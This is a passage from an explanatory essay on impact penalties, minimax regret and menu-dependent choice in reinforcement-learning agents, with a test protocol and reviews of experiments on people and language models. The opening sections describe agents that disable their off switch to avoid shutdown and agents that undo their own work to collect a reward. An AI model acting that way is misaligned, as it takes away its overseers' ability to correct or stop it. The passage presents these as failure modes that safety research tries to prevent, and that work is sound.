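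Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue other goals, because a penalty on losses alone would let the agent disable its off switch. If people are about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch makes it better able to pursue almost any goal. Comparing only the next step can still miss the problem. For example, suppose an auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, the discount factor is 0.996, and the agent has two steps left in which to disable the switch. Disabling it now leaves a value of 250. Doing nothing for one step leaves 249, because the agent could still disable it on the next. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though the agent would be shut down if it kept doing nothing. A version of the method that made only this comparison failed the shutdown test. The remedy is to simulate doing nothing for several more steps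 after either disabling the switch or doing nothing, and then compare the results.

The designer must also decide what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues show how different answers go wrong:

- If the comparison is with the starting state, the agent has an incentive to stop other people's irreversible actions. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it.
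- If the comparison is with a world in which the agent never acted, it may undo its own work. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase breaks in the comparison world.
- If the comparison is with doing nothing for the latest step only, the agent pays for each change once and has no reason to undo it. But an agent that puts a vase on the belt pays nothing when it later breaks, because by then it would break anyway.

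Simulating further steps of inaction also solves the last problem, because the vase breaks in one simulation and not in the other. In small grid worlds, Krakovna and colleagues found that combining either penalty with the latest-step comparison and these simulations avoided the bad incentives they tested for. They do not claim to have found every bad incentive.

The designer also has to choose the weight λ. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero. The net reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and with λ above 1 the agent never finished. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight while the agent is running, using a statistical method that guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The designer then doesn't have to guess the weight,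 but still has to choose what to compare the agent's actions with.

### Writing such values as a reward function

In a single known environment, an ordinary reward function can express penalties like these. The state determines which actions are available and where each one leads, so a designer can calculate the penalty for every state and action and include that number in the reward function.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call a task *modal* if it depends on what the agent could have done. Their example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever returning. They represent such a task as a reward R(s, a, τ), where τ is the environment's rule for where each action leads. In any one environment, some ordinary reward R(s, a) ranks all policies the same way as R(s, a, τ). No single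 ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the task's dependence on τ never affects the ranking.

In the penalty example, suppose two environments differ only in whether inaction leaves an auxiliary value of 6 or 2, and the agent cannot return to the state where it made the choice. One agent always takes the first action and another always takes the second. Neither is ever inactive, so an ordinary reward function gives each agent the same total in both environments. It must therefore rank the two agents the same way in both, but the penalty ranks them in opposite orders. A designer who calculates the penalties in a simulator and copies the numbers to a real robot will keep the simulator's version of inaction, so the designer should copy the formula and recalculate the penalties for the robot.

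Skalse and Abate require a reward function to rank every policy correctly, because training often ends with a policy that isn't optimal. An ordinary reward could always meet the weaker requirement of making one particular deterministic policy optimal.

Minimax regret is harder to express, even on a fixed menu. From {A, B}, the 60:40 mix has a worst expected regret of 2.4, compared with 4 for A and 6 for B, so the rule ranks the mix strictly above both. Expected reward can't do this, because the mix's expected reward is an average of the rewards for A and B and so can't exceed both. Skalse and Abate prove a related result, that no single reward ranks policies by their worst performance on several reward functions, unless one of those functions always gives the lowest score.

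### Whether the dependence is worth having

The usual argument for minimax regret is that it needs no probabilities. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend it for elected decision-makers, who may have to justify a choice once the outcome is known. Dennis and colleagues give a better reason to use it for training agents. Suppose every outcome is either a success or a failure, and the payoff gap between the two is wider than the range of payoffs within either. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret picks a policy that does so. Maximising the worst payoff may not, because a single impossible maze can give every policy the same worst result. Maximising the average payoff may not either, because failing in a few rare mazes can raise the average if it brings slightly better results elsewhere.

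Savage (1972) later listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded frequentistic devices" of statistics and argued for using personal probabilities instead. Anyone who accepts such probabilities can average the regrets, and C then no longer affects the choice between A and B. If the two worlds are equally likely, switching from A to B because C is available raises average regret by 1. Switching also gives power to whoever sets the menu, since a seller who wants to sell B only has to offer C as well.

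Choosing in stages can also make the agent abandon its plan. Suppose it must accept or refuse C before choosing between A and B. Considering all three options, it plans to refuse C and take B. But once it has refused C, regret calculated over A and B alone favours A. The agent will keep to its plan only if it still includes C when calculating regret, even though it can no longer take C.

Impact penalties are justified instead by the possibility that the reward function is wrong. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many goals will probably still be able to pursue the right one after someone corrects the reward. Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random auxiliary rewards prevented side effects in one of their grid worlds. Unlike an entropy bonus, the penalty gives the agent no reason to collect extra options, since it applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Skalse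 and Abate add that tasks about what is possible may transfer better from a simulator to the real world. If the simulator underestimated the risk, an agent that avoids states close to danger has a safety margin that an agent avoiding only the dangerous states lacks.

This justification depends on how good a baseline inaction is. For a robot that is already driving a car, doing nothing may be the most harmful option available. Penalizing any change relative to inaction would then penalize braking, because braking preserves options that a crash would have destroyed. Penalizing only lost options would allow the robot to brake, but would also allow it to disable its off-switch.

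## Testing a trained agent for dependence on unchosen options

A trained agent's choices can depend on options it never took, even when the training formula doesn't favour menu-dependent preferences. The agent may store how options compared within its training menus instead of storing their payoffs. Suppose it learns about an option worth 5 beside one worth 1, and an option worth 8 beside one worth 10. If it stores each payoff minus its pair's average (3 for the first pair, 9 for the second), the 5 scores +2 and the 8 scores −1. These scores give the right choice in both training pairs. But if the agent later has to choose between the 5 and the 8, it takes the 5 and gets 3 less than it could have.

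### How relative scores arise

The stored scores are advantages, which are harmless as a learning signal but can end up in a policy even when the formula is correct. Suppose a softmax policy has an adjustable score for each option and a temperature of 1. Because the probabilities on a menu sum to 1, each update's changes to the scores on that menu sum to zero. If every score starts at zero, the two scores in each training pair therefore sum to zero throughout training. Once the agent has learned both pairs, the 5 has a positive score and the 8 a negative one. On average, the first update already changes the 5's score by +1 times the step size and the 8's by −0.5 times the step size, with or without a baseline.

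The training objective doesn't correct this error, because the agent never has to choose between the 5 and the 8 in training. Any policy that takes the 5 over the 1 and the 10 over the 8 is optimal on the training menus, whatever it chooses on other menus. An agent that estimated the payoffs, as in Q-learning, would learn the values 5 and 8 and choose the 8. Unlike GRPO's overconfident forecasts, this error would disappear if training included the choice between the 5 and the 8.

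The agent's ranking is also stable after training. Adding a third option to a menu of the 5 and the 8 doesn't change the odds that the agent picks the 5 over the 8, so it satisfies Luce's condition on every test menu. But its ranking depends on the menus it trained on, and a tester who only added options after training would not detect this.

### A test protocol

A fuller test therefore varies both the training menus and the test menus:

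1. Train the agent on options in fixed groups, arranged so that some good options are the worst in their group and some poor options are the best in theirs.
2. Stop the learning and offer every pair of options, including pairs from different groups, without revealing the payoffs.
3. Add an option to the test menus, then remove one, then duplicate one.
4. Train a fresh copy of the agent on the same options in different groups, and repeat the tests.

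The quantity to track is the log ratio of two options' probabilities:

L(a, b | M) = log[P(a from M) / P(b from M)].

The log ratio of choices of a to choices of b is positive when the agent picks a more often. Under Luce's condition, it is the same on every menu with both options. A change of sign is a reversal. For a softmax agent, the log ratio equals the difference between the two scores divided by the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the log ratio of the 8 over the 5 should be 1.5, but the agent with relative scores has −1.5. If a fresh copy trains with the 5 beside the 10 and the 8 beside the 1, the 5 scores −2.5 and the 8 scores +3.5, so the log ratio rises to 3. An agent that stores payoffs has a log ratio of 1.5 in both cases.

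Tracking several pairs at once helps identify what changed. If adding an option multiplies all the log ratios by the same factor, the agent has become more or less random overall, as happens with the decoupled entropy bonus. If the log ratios change only for pairs that include a particular option, the agent is treating that option differently.

### Controls

Log ratios estimated from a limited number of choices are noisy. If the agent picks a n_a times and b n_b times, the standard error is about √(1/n_a + 1/n_b). With 73 and 27 picks, the log ratio is 0.99 and its standard error is 0.23. Comparing two menus with 100 choices each can therefore reliably detect only changes of about 0.6 or more, enough to nearly double or halve the odds. Adding an attractive option makes the estimates noisier. With D on the menu, an agent at a temperature of 2 would need about 2.2 million choices to pick A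 100 times. Adding unattractive options or reading the probabilities directly from the network works better.

Exploration can change the odds even when the agent's estimates haven't changed, as in the ε-greedy example, so the tester should switch exploration off or record the estimates as well as the choices. An agent that always takes its top-scoring option has no useful log ratio, so the tester can only look for reversals.

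Adding an option can also change the others' positions in the list. In experiments by Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025), language models favoured the first option listed strongly enough that they would pick it 76% of the time if two options were equally good. If the bias adds a constant to the first option's score, averaging the log ratio over both orders cancels it. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) recommends systematically varying the prompt to measure such effects.

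An option's name can also affect what an agent chooses. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that when language models chose repeatedly among three options with fixed payoffs, changing only the options' labels moved the models from nearly the best possible choices to nearly the worst. The tester should therefore shuffle names between runs, so that the effect of a label isn't mistaken for the effect of adding or duplicating an option.

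Finally, the menu may carry information, as in Sen's invitation to tea. If D was available during training mainly when A's payoff was low, an agent that avoids A when D is available may be reasonably guessing that A's payoff is low. Choosing the menus at random, independently of the payoffs, rules out this explanation. If that isn't possible, the tester can state the payoffs.

### Experiments on people

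Psychologists have used the first two steps of this protocol on people. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments in which a total of 60 participants learned about eight symbols in four fixed pairs. Each symbol brought a gain or a loss of €1 or 10 cents, with a probability of 75% or 25%. Participants then chose one symbol from every possible pair, without seeing the results.

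One symbol earned 7.5 cents on average and was the better of its pair, while another earned 25 cents and was the worse of its pair. Overall, participants chose the 7.5-cent symbol 71% of the time it was available and the 25-cent symbol 41% of the time it was available. Between these two, they chose the 25-cent symbol only 21% of the time, a log ratio of −1.3. They even chose a symbol that lost 25 cents on average over the one that gained 25 cents in 57% of choices between them.

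Bavard and colleagues compared five models of how participants learned. The best one stored a mixture of the actual payoff and a payoff rescaled to the pair. In the transfer test, the rescaled payoff had an average weight of 0.50, where 0 would mean storing only actual payoffs and 1 only rescaled ones. In the opening example, an agent with equal weights would give both the 5 and the 8 a score of 3.5. The weight averaged 0.58 in the experiment where participants sometimes saw the results of unchosen symbols, and 0.34 in the one where they never did.

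Another model stored actual payoffs and rescaled them only at the moment of choice. When payoffs are positive, this rule always makes the better option more likely to be chosen, so it cannot produce a reversal like the one between 7.5 and 25 cents. It fitted the transfer choices worst of the five models.

Participants who relied more on relative scores did better during learning on the pairs with 10-cent payoffs (a correlation of 0.44) but worse in the transfer test (−0.64). This pattern would be expected if rescaling makes small differences easier to learn but discards the information needed to compare options from different pairs.

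Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, tested two ways in which people might rescale payoffs. *Range normalisation* uses the lowest and highest payoffs in the group:

(payoff − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

*Divisive normalisation* divides the payoff by the sum of all the payoffs in the group, so adding an option lowers the scores of the others. The two rules give different scores to an option worth 50:

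| Training group | Range normalisation | Divisive normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 and 50 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 14, 32 and 50 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 14, 50 and 86 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Eight experiments with 500 participants in total favoured range normalisation. Participants chose options that had been the best of three no less often than options that had been the better of two, and if anything slightly more often. They chose an option worth 50 less often if they had learned it beside one worth 86 than if it had been the best in its group.

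Range normalisation didn't fit perfectly, because participants treated middle options as only a little better than the worst ones. Bavard and Palminteri improved the fit by raising the normalised score to a power, which averaged 2.97. At that power, the middle option, worth 50, has a score of about 0.13 instead of 0.50. Participants had rarely chosen the middle options in training. In two further experiments, some groups could see the best option but couldn't choose it in half or three-quarters of the rounds. Those groups chose the middle option more often in training and valued it more highly afterwards. An option's score can therefore depend on how often people choose it as well as on the options shown beside it.

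Participants also rated each option's average payoff from 0 to 100, with no other option on the screen. Bavard and Palminteri used these ratings to predict choices in the transfer test, and the predicted and actual choice rates had a rank correlation of 0.99. Because participants rated one option at a time, a rule that rescales payoffs when options are compared cannot explain the pattern, and the distortion was already present in what participants remembered.

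These transfer tests offered only pairs of options, so they show that people's choices depend on the groups of options they learned from, but not whether adding a third option during the test would change those choices.

### Cumulative reward and attention

A learner could show the same reversals without storing any relative scores. Touchard and Hayes (2025) point out in *Can Visual Fixations Explain Context-Dependent Reinforcement Learning?* that people might keep a running total of each option's payoffs and attend more to the payoffs they receive than to those they miss. Suppose someone trains for 100 rounds on each pair in the opening example, takes the better option in 90 rounds per pair, and notices only the payoffs received. The total is 450 for the 5 and 80 for the 8, so the person later prefers the 5. If the person noticed every payoff, the totals would be 500 and 800, and the person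 would prefer the 8.

Touchard and Hayes tested this explanation by tracking the eye movements of 50 students. The students learned about eight symbols in four pairs, with average payoffs of 15 and 18, 21 and 24, 27 and 30, and 33 and 36. In the transfer test, they chose correctly 86% of the time in the original pairs. When a symbol that had been the worse of its pair was matched with a lower-paying symbol that had been the better of its pair, they chose correctly only 39% of the time.

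The eye movements did not support the explanation. Students looked at the payoffs they had missed almost as often as at the payoffs they received, and the model that added up only the payoffs they looked at was the best fit for just two of them. Models that mixed actual and relative payoffs were the best fit for 40 of the 50 students. The study gives stronger evidence against the role of attention than against running totals, because among the mixed models that ignored eye movements, the one that tracked averages was the best fit for 14 students and the one that tracked totals for 13.

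Hoxha and Palminteri (2025), in *Introducing the CORTEX database*, note that researchers still disagree about how to design these experiments and what process makes learning depend on context.

### Experiments on language models

In *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, Hayes and colleagues gave similar tests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. They adapted five tasks from studies of people and ran each combination of model, task and prompt 30 times, for 1,200 runs in total. The options were slot machines named with random letters. The models' weights were fixed, so the models could learn only from the prompt, which listed the payoffs of all the machines in every earlier round. A model could have found the best machine by averaging each machine's listed payoffs.

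One prompt listed only the payoffs, and another also stated how they compared in each round. The added comparisons raised accuracy in the original groups from 75% to 82%, but lowered it in the transfer test from 77% to 73%. Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the models chose, more often than a payoff maximiser would, options that had usually beaten others in their group. They did so in two of the five tasks with the plain prompt and in four with the comparisons. The fifth task could not reveal this bias because it had no pairs in which payoff and standing within the group conflicted.

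The clearest reversal came from GPT-4 in a smaller task with two pairs of machines. The better machine in one pair paid $18 on average, and the worse machine in the other paid $21. GPT-4 chose the $21 machine in 1 of 57 valid runs. The log ratio is about −4.0 with a standard error of 1.0, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the result.

A learning bias can also produce reversals, even when stored values are absolute. The models seemed to learn more from results that confirmed their choices, which were better-than-expected results from the chosen option and worse-than-expected results from the unchosen one. In one task, each machine paid 1 or 0. The machines in one pair paid out 10% and 40% of the time, and those in the other 60% and 90%. For the plain prompt, Hayes and colleagues estimated average learning rates of 0.488 for confirming results and 0.155 for the others. With those rates,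 a learner that always takes the better machine in each pair ends up valuing the 40% machine at 0.68 and the 60% machine at 0.32. Learning models without relative scores generally fitted the choices in that task better. In the other tasks, Hayes and colleagues concluded that confirmation bias could not explain the size of the effect.

They also examined the internal activity of Gemma 7B, a smaller model not trained to follow instructions or chat. They tested whether each of the 3,072 units in its final hidden layer tracked the difference between two options' actual payoffs or the difference between their relative payoffs. With the plain prompt, 19% of the units tracked actual payoffs and 3% tracked relative payoffs. With the added comparisons, 2% tracked actual payoffs and 72% tracked relative payoffs. The way a prompt presents the results can therefore change which kind of payoff the same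 network mainly represents.

Hayes and colleagues ran their main experiments in March and April 2024, and there seems to be no published replication with models from 2026. Newer models might do better because many reason before answering, whereas the prompt in these experiments told the models not to explain their choices. An earlier study, *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), found the bias in GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B. Hayes and colleagues report that asking those models to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing almost eliminated it. But greater ability alone may not reduce the bias, since GPT-4, the most advanced of the four models in the 2025 study, showed the strongest bias overall.

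### Finding the cause

If two tests differ only in their menus and the agent's ranking reverses, its choices depend on the menu. The reversal alone does not show whether the cause is the agent's objective, its stored estimates or its rule for turning estimates into choices. The table shows what to expect when only one of these is the cause.

| Test | Objective depends on the menu | Stored estimates are relative | Choice rule depends on the menu |
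|---|---|---|---|
| Regroup the options in training | No change | Ranking can reverse | No change |
| Add an option after training | Ranking can reverse | No change | Odds or ranking can change |
| Ask for each option's payoff separately | Correct answers | Distorted answers | Correct answers |
| State the true payoffs | Effect remains | Effect disappears | Effect remains |
| Always take the option the agent scores highest | Effect remains | Effect remains | Effect disappears |

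A tester can identify relative estimates by regrouping the options and asking about them separately. To separate the other two causes, the tester first makes sure the agent has the right payoffs, then replaces its choice rule with one that always takes the highest-scoring option. An agent that minimises worst-case regret would still switch from A to B when C appears, because its scores include the comparison with C. An ε-greedy agent would return to a fixed ranking.

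This last step requires access to the agent's scores. Without that access, the tester can resume training a copy of the agent on the larger menu. If the training objective favours A on that menu, and the agent explores enough, it should learn to take A again. If the objective favours B, further training will strengthen the reversal. The agent that took the 5 over the 8 would start to correct its mistake once it received payoffs from that pair.

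Resumed training is less conclusive for a network whose learned goals may differ from its training objective, because it might remove a learned preference for options that used to win, and the tester would then wrongly blame the estimates. It is better to tell the network the payoffs first, while its weights are fixed. The effect of asking language models to estimate payoffs suggests that poor estimates caused much of their bias, because a model that valued beating the alternatives for its own sake would have less reason to change its choice. But the instruction may also have changed how the models chose. Asking for the estimates after the choice, in a separate copy of the conversation, would help distinguish the two explanations.
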